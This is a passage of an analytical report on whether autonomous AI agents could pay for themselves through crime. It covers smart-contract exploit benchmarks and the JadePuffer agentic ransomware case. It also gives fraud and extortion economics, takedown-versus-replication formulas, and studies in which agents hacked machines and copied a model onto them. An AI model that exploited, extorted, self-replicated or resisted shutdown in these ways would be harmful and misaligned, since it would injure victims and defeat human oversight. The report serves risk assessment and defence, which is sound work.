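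Later results suggest that the ability is spreading to cheaper models. *CyberChainBench* (2026), a June benchmark, reports that DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6% at exploiting past flaws for $0.37 per case. Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% for $4.45, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.2% for $14.92. DeepSeek V4 took $44.7 million in simulation. The contracts again had known flaws, so the benchmark does not measure profit. But DeepSeek V4 cost about a twelfth as much as Opus 4.7 and scored only six points lower, which suggests that a thief without access to the best models may not be at much of a disadvantage. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its strongest released models for cyber work overall, so the May figures are probably already out of date.

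### How much a flaw has to be worth

Simulated revenue becomes useful for forecasting only with an estimate of how rare flaws are. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, supply one in a formula for the expected profit from analysing a single contract:

Π(ρ, d) = ρ × P(τ ≤ W − d) × S × R̄ − C̄

The terms are:

- ρ, the share of contracts that have an exploitable flaw.
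- P(τ ≤ W − d), the probability that the agent finishes in time. The analysis takes time τ, the flaw stays open for time W, and the agent starts after a delay d.
- S, the chance that the model writes a working exploit.
- R̄, the average amount taken, with each theft capped at $20,000 so that a few huge ones do not dominate the result.
- C̄, the cost of analysing one contract. Gervais and Zhou use a figure that 95% of their runs stayed below, plus $3 for overheads.

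The paper's main result is that attackers break even on flaws worth $6,000 when one contract in 1,000 has a flaw. According to The Register's *At last, a use case for AI agents with sky-high ROI* (2025), the paper put the price of 1,000 scans at about $3,000. The best model, o3-pro, had a 46.5% chance of writing a working exploit in time if it started immediately. An attacker therefore needs to find slightly more than two flawed contracts, on average, for each successful theft, which takes about 2,000 scans and costs about $6,000.

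GPT-5's two flaws were worth $1,847 on average, less than a third of that threshold. The sweep still made a profit because it cost $1.22 per contract instead of about $3, and because it succeeded once in 1,425 contracts, while Gervais and Zhou's figures imply about once in 2,150. The two studies therefore give fairly similar rates of usable flaws but differ on overheads, which decide the outcome. If Gervais and Zhou's $3 had been added to the cost of each GPT-5 run, the sweep would have lost $8,329.

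How quickly an attacker has to act is less clear, because the paper gives conflicting figures. Gervais and Zhou write in the text that o3-pro stays profitable with a 30-day delay when 0.1% of contracts have flaws, while their chart caption gives 0.6% for the same delay. Zhou repeated the lower figure to The Register, but the higher one fits the paper's other numbers better. With a delay of only seven days, o3-pro's chance of success falls to 21%. If 0.1% of contracts have flaws, average revenue at the maximum value of $20,000 is then $4.20 per contract. An average o3-pro run cost $3.59, and overheads would bring that to about $6.60 or more, so the attacker would lose money well before 30 days. At 0.6%, average revenue would be $25.20, comfortably above the cost.

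The formula also depends on historical data that may no longer apply. Gervais and Zhou estimated how long flaws stay open from 19 thefts, half of which involved flaws that had been open for more than 24 days. The thefts happened before many people had agents that could search for flaws. Gervais and Zhou acknowledge that attackers with the same system would behave differently, so the old data would not hold. Zhou told The Register that the system had not yet found any zero-days for the paper.

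### What thieves took in 2026

Real thefts are far larger than anything GPT-5 found. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) counted 207 cryptocurrency hacks between January and June, up from 83 in the same months of 2025. The median loss was about $219,000. An agent that stole that much once and kept the money would meet the break-even condition for more than four years at the $133 a day that Bottleneck Labs' agents spent on inference.

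However, the published counts leave out nearly everything that would lower this figure. They exclude searches that found nothing, and thefts as small as those GPT-5 simulated may never be recorded.

Most of the money stolen in crypto hacks comes from attacks other than code exploits. Code exploits made up 125 of the 207 hacks, but TRM Labs attributes about 76% of losses to attacks on the systems, credentials and keys that control funds, which were only about 15% of incidents. Two April thefts that it links to North Korea, from Drift and KelpDAO, came to $577 million. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) cites the security company Blockaid, which traced two of the half-year's four largest thefts to a pattern that begins with deceiving people on LinkedIn. Xiao and colleagues excluded stolen keys and social engineering from SCONE-bench because their agent could not attempt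 them. Their statement that agents could have carried out more than half of 2025's blockchain exploits therefore applies to code exploits, which are more common, but not to the attacks that bring in most of the money.

Several firms keep counts, and all of them find that a few thefts dominate:

| Period | Who reports it | Thefts | Total | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2026 | TRM Labs | 207 | $972 million | Two thefts, 59% |
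| January–June 2026 | The Block, from Blockaid | record number | over $1 billion | North Korea-linked groups, nearly $600 million |
| November 2026 | CoinLab, from PeckShield | 64 | $268.8 million | One theft, 49% |

Unchained (2026), also using Blockaid's figures, reports that the four largest incidents of the half-year took $707 million and the other 200 or more took $358 million combined. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that wallet breaches accounted for $207.6 million of the $268.2 million that the security company CertiK recorded that month.

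TRM Labs' figures give a rough ceiling on what code exploits earn. If 76% of the $972 million came from attacks on keys and systems, and another $24 million from a physical attack, at most about $209 million is left for the 125 code exploits over six months. That would cover inference for about 8,600 agents at $133 a day each, but only if human thieves took none of it. The money could easily support the first self-financing agent, but not a very large population unless thefts grew or agents became much cheaper.

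AI may have found the flaw used in one large theft. In the summer of 2026, thieves emptied thousands of Coldcard devices, which store the keys to people's bitcoin offline. InternetUA's *Злам криптогаманців Coldcard* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg's, put the loss at about $86 million by early August, and CoinLab later put it at $130 million. Coinkite, which makes the devices, said it could only assume that someone had used AI to search old versions of its public code. Coinkite had checked the code with one of the best models, which missed the flaw. Its explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from the code having been public for years. If it is right, using AI to find the flaw was very profitable, but the money probably went to a person, since neither report suggests that an agent kept it.

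Thieves cannot always spend what they steal. After thieves took $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October, companies that issue dollar-linked cryptocurrencies froze about half of it, according to Reuters' *World's biggest crypto heist* (2026). They would probably make less effort to freeze a few thousand dollars. But GPT-5's margin was so small that losing even 6% of its takings would have caused a loss.

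### Bounties and the price of a flaw

An agent that finds a flaw can also report it for a reward. Zhou told The Register that bounties for smart contracts are often capped at 10% of the money at risk. Under that cap, a flaw that lets a thief take $100,000 earns an honest finder at most $10,000. At $3 a scan, the theft would pay for about 33,000 more scans and the bounty for about 3,300. Gervais and Zhou therefore put the break-even value for defenders at $60,000, ten times the figure for attackers.

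A 10% reward for GPT-5's two flaws would have been $369, about a ninth of what the search cost. In practice, the agent would probably have received nothing, since one developer never replied and the other could not be found. A lawful agent would therefore have lost most or all of what it spent on a search that would have earned a thief a small profit. This supports Qu and colleagues' worry that agents may drift towards crime because it pays better.

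Some owners offer the same terms to people who have already robbed them as to people who report flaws. White's *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* describes how an attacker stole that sum from Hydration, a financial service with its own blockchain. Hydration paused its network and offered the attacker 10% to return the assets. If a thief can expect such an offer, reporting a flaw first has little financial advantage over stealing the money and negotiating afterwards.

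Bounty hunting could still pay for more valuable flaws. The median theft in TRM Labs' count was several times Gervais and Zhou's $60,000 threshold, so an agent that found flaws exposing that much money and received 10% of it as a bounty might support itself honestly. But someone would have to read its reports, and The Register notes that curl, a widely used open-source project, has banned AI-generated reports because so many described flaws that did not exist.

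A thief cannot simply withdraw money through a flaw in a browser, phone or operating system, but can sell a working exploit. Cheng and colleagues mention this trade because a buyer may get only one attempt, which makes reliability valuable. They also report two tests of whether models can turn a known flaw into a working attack. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. In ExploitGym, it succeeded on 157 of 898 flaws within two hours by the intended route, while the earlier Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15.

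Developers had already fixed all of these flaws, so the exploits were not zero-days and would not sell for zero-day prices. The results could still affect prices, because few people have had the specialised skill to write reliable exploits. Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months of May 2026, and exploit writing to become "increasingly commoditized". More sellers would normally lower prices. An agent selling exploits would also need to find buyers who trusted it, and in real businesses agents have been worst at finding buyers.

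### More flaws and more people looking for them

Thieves are exploiting more flaws than before, at least in cryptocurrency. Blockaid verified about 3.4 times as many incidents in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, according to Unchained. TRM Labs attributes much of the increase in its own count to smart contract exploits. AI could make usable flaws even more plentiful by making them cheaper to find.

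When more software flaws are found, each one becomes less valuable to criminals who sell exploits, but not necessarily to those who use them to steal. A broker who can choose among ten similar exploits will pay less for each. But a smart contract that holds $50,000 still holds $50,000 after someone finds a flaw in a different contract. A flaw loses value to a thief when someone else finds the same one, because another thief could take all the money first or the owner could secure it.

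In Xiao and colleagues' test, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 apparently found the same two flaws in two contracts. The rescuer independently found one of these flaws and the thief found the other, so each had at least three finders. If this is typical, different searchers mostly find the same flaws, and being first matters much more than being able to search.

Suppose several equally fast agents sweep the same contracts at GPT-5's cost. A single agent would make a profit of $218. With two, each would get half the revenue on average and lose $1,629. If model prices then fell tenfold, a sweep would cost $348, and about ten agents could share the revenue and still profit. Cheaper models may therefore increase the number of searchers without increasing what each one earns. Those searchers include human criminals, who can afford to lose money for a month.

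Cryptocurrency thefts became more frequent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and most were smaller, which fits growing competition. TRM Labs recorded $2.3 billion in losses in the first half of 2025, including $1.5 billion stolen from the exchange Bybit. The other 82 hacks averaged about $10 million. In the first half of 2026, the 205 hacks other than the Drift and KelpDAO thefts averaged about $1.9 million. Better defences or lower cryptocurrency prices could also have reduced the average, and a lower average does not show that any particular thief earned less.

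Gervais and Zhou's tenfold gap compares thieves with outsiders who hunt for bounties, so it leaves out a large advantage that owners have in defending their own contracts. An owner can check one contract for about $1.22, while finding each flawed one with GPT-5 cost $1,738. Owners would also keep all the money they protected, rather than a tenth of it. Zhou recommends that projects run such tools on their own code continuously instead of waiting for others to report problems.

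*When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) describes another kind of defence, which makes a contract harder for AI systems to analyse without changing what it does. In tests on 341 contracts, a GPT model at least partly identified the flaw in 164 without the protection and 19 with it. The number fell from 109 to 19 for a Claude model and from 187 to 100 for a GLM model. A searcher using the GPT model would have to pay to analyse nearly nine times as many contracts for each flaw it found, which would turn a 6% margin into a large loss. The protection worked much less well against GLM, and attackers may learn to get around it.

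None of this helps unless owners act, and neither owner in Xiao and colleagues' test did. Fixing a flaw also seems to be harder for models than exploiting it. In *CyberChainBench*, the best model at repairs scored 22.6% on easy cases and 11.1% on hard ones, while the top models scored above 25% at exploiting the hard ones. A fast enough agent will have something to steal as long as some owners are absent.

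Other searchers would probably be faster than a rogue agent, however. If the agent depends on an open-weight model, it may be half a year behind the best closed models in cyber ability, by Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview through its Project Glasswing programme but kept it from the public, so some of the best-equipped searchers are trying to fix flaws. People may already have checked older contracts with several better models before the agent examines them, and on new contracts it would be competing with people who have stronger tools. They may leave mostly small sums like those in GPT-5's two contracts, and other people got to both of those within days or weeks.

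## Whether extortion and fraud can pay without people

Extortion and fraud bring in money only if the victim decides to send it, whereas a thief can rob a smart contract without its owner's cooperation. These crimes therefore require both the ability to break into a computer and the ability to get strangers to part with money, which is the task agents have done worst in real businesses.

### Ransomware as a business

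Ransomware victims pay, usually in cryptocurrency, for a key to their encrypted data, a promise that the attackers will delete copied data, or both. Several parties often share the proceeds. In ransomware-as-a-service, one group maintains the software and its affiliates carry out the attacks for a cut. Other criminals sell access to networks, rent out servers or convert the payments into ordinary money. Crowdfund Insider's *On-Chain Ransomware Payments Dip Slightly but Remain Relatively Stable* reports that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, similarly describes the trade as a network of linked services.

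Coveware helps victims respond to extortion. Its *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) distinguishes high-volume campaigns against mid-sized companies from costly, targeted attacks on large ones. The Akira group's high-volume approach costs little and generally leads to lower demands, but a larger share of its victims pay than average. An agent with little money would presumably start with the high-volume approach.

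Most victims in Coveware's cases do not pay. Coveware's payment rate was 23% in the third quarter of 2025, then a record low, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the rate had fallen to a new low by the second quarter of 2026, and that only 15% of victims paid when attackers had stolen data without encrypting it. The security company Sophos reports a much higher rate of 48% in its 2026 survey, but that figure covers only victims whose data the attackers had encrypted.

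| Source | Victims covered | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Coveware, third quarter of 2025 | All its cases | 23% |
| Coveware, second quarter of 2026 | Data theft only | 15% |
| Sophos, 2026 | Victims with encrypted data | 48% |

These figures are closer than they look. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of the attacks Sophos covered. If none of the other victims paid, about 27% of all victims paid, not far from Coveware's 23%.

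Among victims who paid, the median ransom in Coveware's cases was about $140,000 in the third quarter of 2025 and $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The average rose over the same period from about $377,000 to $1,880,612 because a few victims paid exceptionally large ransoms. Counting attacks that earned nothing, the average attack in Coveware's cases brought in about $87,000 in the third quarter of 2025. That would pay for nearly two years of inference at the $133 a day that Bottleneck Labs' agents spent. But Coveware's cases include only attacks that got far enough for the victim to seek help, and experienced criminals carried out many of them.

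Ransomware attackers worldwide received about $820 million in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures in The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*. That was about 8% less than in 2024, although gangs claimed about 50% more attacks. Bashir (2026) reports from the same data that the median payment rose 368%. Coveware's median fell 65% in a single quarter of 2025, so estimates of the typical ransom evidently depend heavily on whose payments they include.

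The FBI's estimate of the ransomware market is about 25 times smaller than Chainalysis's. Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site, reports that the bureau received more than 3,600 ransomware complaints in 2025, with losses of $32.3 million. The FBI considers that an understatement because many victims leave out downtime and repairs. The figure also includes only losses reported to the bureau, while Chainalysis adds up payments it can see on blockchains.

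### What a victim gets for the money

A victim who decides on purely financial grounds should pay no more than

p × L

where L is the loss that getting the data back would prevent and p is the chance that the attacker will deliver. If the data is worth $500,000 to a company and it thinks a key is 90% likely to work, paying anything up to $450,000 makes sense. At 20%, the limit is $100,000. If the company knows the key is gone, the limit is zero, however valuable the data. Frightened victims may pay more than this, and a company with good backups has a small L and may pay nothing even to a gang it trusts.

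A victim soon finds out whether a decryption key works, but can never confirm that a thief has deleted every copy of a file. In February 2024, police from several countries took down LockBit, one of the best-known ransomware groups, and discovered that it had kept data it had promised to delete. Coveware writes that many advisers had recommended paying LockBit because it seemed to have a strong financial reason to keep its word. In June 2026, a group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a second criminal group turned out to have samples of the data and the victims' names. SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining* quotes Coveware's view that paying to suppress stolen data has "de minimis to zero utility". Victims seem to be reaching the same conclusion, since only 15% of them now pay for suppression.

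A gang's record therefore affects its income, and a new agent has no record. Advisers look at how earlier victims of the same ransomware fared, though Coveware warns that this can mislead. In January 2020 it was handling a case that involved Dharma, a ransomware strain with a fairly reliable record, when the attackers disappeared for several weeks. They later said that a virus had sickened their whole team. Coveware took this for an excuse at first, but later concluded that they might have had COVID-19. An agent that lost its hosting account during a negotiation would also stop responding to its victim, possibly for good.

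The evidence that reputation is essential is mixed. Attackers without a group, whom Coveware labels "Lone Wolf", were the largest category in its cases in the second quarter of 2026, at 17%. Attackers without a well-known name can evidently get as far as making a demand. But the 17% is a share of attacks, and Coveware does not give the same breakdown for payments.

### What the JadePuffer agent did

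JadePuffer, the attack that people prepared and an AI agent carried out, is the best public test of an agent's ability to commit extortion. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), a report for the cloud security company Sysdig, describes it as the first documented case of "agentic ransomware". The agent entered a server through a known software flaw, collected passwords and keys, and looked for other systems it could reach. The main target was a separate database server at an organisation Sysdig has not named. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records there, deleted the originals, and left a ransom note with a Bitcoin address and an email contact. It then deleted whole databases.

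There is strong evidence that the agent used a language model. It ran more than 600 separate pieces of code, many with plain-English comments explaining their purpose. When a login failed, it worked out why and issued a correct fix 31 seconds later. It also acted on information that Sysdig had hidden in ordinary prose, which an automated scanner could not have understood. None of its techniques was new. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), Clark and a colleague, Crystal Morin, described the agent as noisy and persistent, and Morin said the extortion stage took about 30 minutes.

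The attack failed as extortion from the start. The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once, and neither saved it nor sent it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim could not recover the records even by paying. The agent wrote in its comments that it had copied the databases to another server before deleting them, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy. The agent was therefore demanding money for data that it probably could not return. In the formula, p was close to zero, and a well-advised victim would have had no financial reason to pay.

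It is also unclear who would have received the money. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is an example used throughout Bitcoin's documentation, so a model could easily have reproduced it from its training data. It is also a working address, which had received about 46 bitcoin over 737 transactions and had a balance of zero. That total covers the address's whole history, so it is not evidence of ransoms. Clark could not tell whether the operator controlled the address or the agent had invented the payment details, in which case a ransom would have gone to a stranger. Sysdig reports no payment by the victim.

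The same operator apparently struck again within weeks. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a follow-up campaign that used software built to destroy AI model files. Clark estimated on the podcast that rebuilding a medium-sized model could cost a company up to $500,000, giving it a strong reason to pay for an intact copy, but the system under attack held no such files. The second ransom note contained the same Bitcoin address. That would happen if the operator had chosen the address, but a model that had memorised it from a famous example might well repeat it too, so the match does not settle who owns it.

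Morin argued that ransomware used to require both technical skill and the business sense to persuade a victim to pay, and that a criminal now needs only a language model. JadePuffer supports the technical half of this claim. The agent completed nearly all the technical work of a ransomware attack, but the key was lost, so it had nothing to sell the victim. There is no sign that it negotiated with anyone or persuaded anyone. The lost key may be a mistake that later agents do not repeat, so JadePuffer does not show that agents are incapable of extortion. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware Is the Emerging Threat That Could Bring Down Your Organization* describes an earlier prototype, built by New York University researchers, that could choose which data to target and write a personalised ransom note, but a proof of concept cannot show whether a real victim would pay.

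### The dispute over "fully autonomous"

Clark's report described "a complete extortion operation driven end-to-end by a large language model". *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026) described the campaign as "completely driven" by a model, and some coverage went further, saying it ran without any human oversight.

Within days, Clark added in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that a human had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim. The agent also logged in to the victim's database with credentials it had not found there. Clark described their origin as unknown in his report, while CyberScoop took them as a sign that a person had obtained them in an earlier break-in. By August, Clark was saying that "there's always a human behind it".

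Commentators drew different conclusions. The news site Silicon Canals wrote that the autonomy narrative "unravels on closer inspection". HSToday's *The 'First' AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* found no contradiction, because the agent had handled the technical execution and Sysdig had claimed no more than that. The security company Expel put "first" in quotation marks in the title of *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (2026). HSToday is right about the technical claim, but "end-to-end" was a poor description of a crime in which someone other than the agent supplied the victim, servers and password.

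The human share of the work matters a great deal for break-even. An agent with no sponsor would have to rent servers, obtain its own access to a victim's systems, and choose a victim able and willing to pay. On Qu and colleagues' ladder, JadePuffer's agent is still at Level 1, a tool that depends on its owner for resources. The distinction matters less to victims. Heath Renfrow of Fenix24, a breach-recovery firm, sensibly told Muncaster that organisations should not dwell on whether an attacker is "AI-powered", since the damage is the same.

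A newer case that Bitdefender investigated, the 3AM ransomware attack on a British school in September 2026, suggests a different division of labour. Baciu found that after a failed command, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, however much of the command had changed, while moving on to a new task took minutes. Baciu interprets this as a person choosing each step and a model handling the retries, but could not see the attacker's machine to confirm it. Clark said in August that Sysdig was tracking more than 100 attackers who relied on agents, and that JadePuffer's agent had gone well beyond most of the others.

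### An attack for the price of a coffee

In September 2026, *AI-powered ransomware has arrived* (Sandle, 2026) carried a headline saying that criminals could now launch such attacks for less than the cost of a coffee. Sysdig's report gives no dollar figure. Clark wrote only that the skill needed to run ransomware has fallen to "whatever it costs to run an agent", and that an agent on stolen accounts costs its operator close to nothing.

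A rough estimate makes it plausible that the computing cost about as much as a coffee. Suppose each of JadePuffer's 600 pieces of code was one step that added 1,000 tokens to the job, 200 of them written by the model. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Astra, running every step in one session would cost about $190, nearly all of it for rereading earlier tokens. Splitting the job into six sessions of 100 steps would reduce the cost to about $43. With a model a twelfth as expensive, roughly the cost gap between DeepSeek V4 and Opus 4.7 on *CyberChainBench*, the six sessions would cost about $3.60. Sysdig could not identify JadePuffer's model, so the true figure could lie anywhere in this range or outside it. CyberScoop reported signs of several models, but according to Silicon Canals, Clark later explained that the agent had stolen the access keys in question and that they did not show which model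 was running it.

However, the price of launching an attack covers only one attempt. If each attempt cost $4 in computing and one in 500 led to a payment, the computing would cost $2,000 per ransom. The price also leaves out the rented servers, the earlier break-in that probably supplied the password, the hours a person spent preparing, and everything after the ransom note, including negotiating and collecting the money.

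Even $2,000 is trivial compared with a median ransom of $150,000. An agent that collected ransoms of that size would cover the cost of its attempts if one in 37,500 led to payment. If ransoms were $1,000, it would need one in 250. So the coffee claim may be roughly true, but it is weak evidence about whether an agent could support itself by extortion. The cost of inference was probably never the main obstacle to extortion. JadePuffer's operator could have run the agent for free and still earned nothing, because the victim had no reason to pay.

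### From a ransom to money an agent can spend

A ransom helps an agent only if the agent can spend it. Bitcoin's ledger is public, so Chainalysis can add up ransom payments and Sysdig could look up the history of the address in JadePuffer's note. An exchange or a hosting company can also use the ledger to check whether a payment comes from a known crime. A victim who reports an attack can usually give the police the payment address.

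Companies that issue dollar-linked cryptocurrencies can also freeze them. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*, from Chainalysis, notes that issuers often do so when they learn criminals are involved, and that the issuer Tether has frozen addresses linked to scams, terrorist financing and sanctions evasion. Ransom payments are still mostly in bitcoin, so these freezes probably affect fraud more than ransomware.

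Most stolen money appears to reach someone who can use it. According to Security Point Break, an FBI team that tries to stop fraudulent transfers handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft in 2025 and froze $679 million of it, or 58%. The frozen money was still only about 3% of the $20.877 billion that Americans reported losing to online crime that year. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) cites an estimate by Chainalysis that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Even the roughly $3 billion that issuers froze after the Binance theft would be less than 4% of that.

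These results come from human criminals, who have partners, contacts and bank accounts. An agent working alone might do worse, though it would have the advantage of needing computing power rather than cash.

If the authorities froze 58% of an agent's income, it would need about 2.4 times as many paying victims to break even. That would ruin an agent with a thin margin but would hardly matter to one that collected six-figure ransoms at a cost of a few dollars each. A freeze can also lock up an agent's reserve as well as its latest payment.

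According to Chainalysis, as reported by Crowdfund Insider, sanctions and takedowns of services such as criminal hosting have raised costs for attackers. A gang can spread those costs over many victims, but a new agent would face them before any victim had paid it.

### Fraud

Fraud brings in far more money than ransomware. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) cites FBI figures showing that online fraud cost victims $17.7 billion in 2025, or 85% of all reported losses. Total reported losses rose 26% in a year. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, cryptocurrency scams alone accounted for $11.36 billion. The FBI also received 89,129 complaints about extortion, which it counts separately from ransomware, and 72,984 about investment scams.

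The bureau counted AI-related scams separately for the first time in that report. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) puts them at 22,364 complaints and almost $893 million in losses, or about $40,000 per complaint. One theft of that size would pay for about 300 days of inference at $133 a day. But AI-related scams can include those in which a person used AI to write messages or imitate a voice, so the total does not show how much, if anything, agents took on their own. The average also excludes failed attempts.

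Fraud suits an agent better than ransomware in one respect, because a fraudster never has to restore anything, so a mistake like JadePuffer's lost key would not ruin the crime. Fraud also consists largely of conversation, which language models are good at. If an agent does come to support itself through crime, fraud seems more likely than ransomware, but nobody has published a case of an agent supporting itself through fraud.

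The most lucrative deceptions still involve people, sometimes in person. The jump in the average payment Coveware reported came mainly from Silent Ransom, a group that steals files from law firms and threatens to publish them. Its members telephone employees and pose as technical support. In some recent attacks, they walked into the offices, pretended to be maintenance staff and copied files from the firms' machines. An agent might make the telephone calls, but it would have to hire someone for the visit. Coveware found that such calls led to much of the data theft that quarter and saw no sign of them slowing, so the part of extortion that an agent could conceivably copy is growing too.

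### Why a large market says little about one newcomer

Running an agent at $133 a day costs about $48,500 a year, which is 0.006% of what ransomware attackers received in 2025 and 0.0003% of what fraudsters took from Americans. The market is large enough to support an agent, but its size does not show how much a newcomer would earn, because nothing guarantees the newcomer any share. Andon Labs' café, for example, still has few customers despite the enormous market for restaurant meals.

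The totals are also very unevenly divided. Coveware's average payment in the second quarter of 2026 was about 12.5 times its median. Ten ransoms would have that average and median if nine were $150,000 and the tenth was about $17.5 million, in which case one attacker would have taken 93% of the money. Incidents are also concentrated, though less so. The incident response firm Arete attributes almost a third of its cases in the first quarter of 2026 to two groups, Akira and Qilin, down from late 2025.

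An additional attack may bring in much less than the average one. Between 2024 and 2025, claimed attacks rose by about half while total payments fell by 8%, so revenue per claimed attack fell by about 39%. Judging by those totals, the extra attacks added no revenue. However, gangs tend to publicly name victims who refuse to pay, so part of the increase in claimed attacks may reflect more refusals rather than more attacks. Either way, a newcomer would face more competing attackers and fewer victims who pay.

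A newcomer's estimated earnings are the number of attacks that reach valuable data multiplied by the share of victims who pay, the size of a payment and the fraction of it that the attacker can spend. The table shows this calculation for one month. The gang's payment rate and typical ransom are Coveware's figures from 2025, and the rest are made up for illustration.

| | Established gang | New agent |
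|---|---|---|
| Attacks that reach valuable data | 10 | 10 |
| Victims who pay | 23% | 1% |
| Typical payment | $140,000 | $10,000 |
| Share the attacker can spend | 70% | 40% |
| Expected income for the month | $225,400 | $400 |

The gang and the agent work in the same $820 million market and break into the same number of organisations, but the gang earns more than 500 times as much. A month of inference would cost the agent about $4,000, and its income covers a tenth of that. It would break even if 10% of its victims paid instead of 1%, or if it could collect $100,000 at a time instead of $10,000. Getting better at breaking in would also help, but the agent would have to get into 100 organisations a month to make up for victims who do not believe it, and each of them might call the police.

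## Whether an agent can keep itself running against shutdown

Even an agent that pays all its bills stops running if its hosting company closes its account, unless it has copies elsewhere. How long it lasts therefore depends on how quickly it makes new copies and how quickly defenders remove them.

### Births and deaths

Qu and colleagues write the condition for survival as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

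Here λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies appear and λ_takedown is the rate at which defenders shut copies down, both measured per running copy. If defenders shut down 5% of copies each day, a copy lasts 20 days on average, and to meet the condition it must produce more than one new working copy in that time.

With constant rates, a population of N copies becomes N × e^((λ_spawn − λ_takedown) × t) after t days. The table starts with 100 copies, each of which produces a new one every 20 days on average.

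| Copies shut down per day | Average life of a copy | Successors per copy | Copies after 30 days | Copies after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33 days | 1.7 | 182 | 605 |
| 5% | 20 days | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 8% | 12.5 days | 0.6 | 41 | 7 |

Defenders can therefore shrink the population by shortening the average life of a copy enough, without finding every copy at once. The population in the bottom row would still take about five months to shrink to a single copy.

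Small populations can die out even when the condition holds. If the two rates stay constant and copies fail independently, a population that starts with n copies eventually dies out with probability (λ_takedown / λ_spawn)^n. At the rates in the top row of the table, that probability would be 60% for a population starting with one copy and 0.6% for one starting with ten. An agent is therefore easiest to stop in its first days, before it has spread.

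Copies that share a weakness do not fail independently. If 80 of the 100 copies rent from one hosting company and it closes all their accounts in an afternoon, the other 20 would need about 80 days to grow back to 100 at the growth rate in the top row. An agent that depends on a closed model is more vulnerable because the model's developer could cut off every copy by denying the agent access.

Shutdowns also raise the income an agent needs, and the break-even formula leaves out this cost. If a new copy costs $100 and defenders remove 5% of copies a day, keeping the population the same size costs $5 a day per copy.

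### What the early tests measured

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at METR (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for what an agent would need to do to survive and spread by itself. Such an agent can make money, buy computing power with it, install itself on new systems and improve itself there, and change its approach when a plan fails. The definition does not require an agent to escape from its developer, since someone might leak or steal the model's files.

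Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from GPT-4 and an early Claude model and gave each 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a set of files. Others included creating a Bitcoin wallet, installing an open model on a rented server and obtaining a consenting student's password by deception. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one attempt at the deception task, the agent researched someone else with the student's name.

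The researchers judged the 12 tasks easier than surviving in the real world, so they concluded that the agents were "far from capable" of replication and adaptation. They had also helped the agents considerably by supplying accounts for most tasks, because the agents often failed to open their own, and by overriding refusals. No task required an agent to earn money, although earning comes first in the paper's definition of replication and adaptation.

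The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a larger set of tests called RepliBench in April 2025. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes its four areas as obtaining resources, getting a model's files, setting the model up on new computers, and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at the rest.

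Two features of the scoring make those results weaker than they look. The halfway mark is a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, an agent with a success rate of only 6.7% per attempt would reach it. RepliBench also scores each skill separately and never tests them all in sequence. An agent with a 70% chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four only 24% of the time.

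*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies that addressed it had conflicting results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely replication is. Studies since then have filled much of the gap between showing that agents have the separate skills needed for replication and showing that they can produce a working copy of themselves.

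### Palisade's study

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research reported that agents had broken into other computers and set up working copies of a model there. The researchers believe they were the first to show the whole sequence. Each agent received one instruction and no further help. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

The best success rate rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The headline figures exclude runs where the model refused the task, so the table also shows rates that count refusals as failures.

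| Agent's model | Files it copied | Success, refusals left out | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
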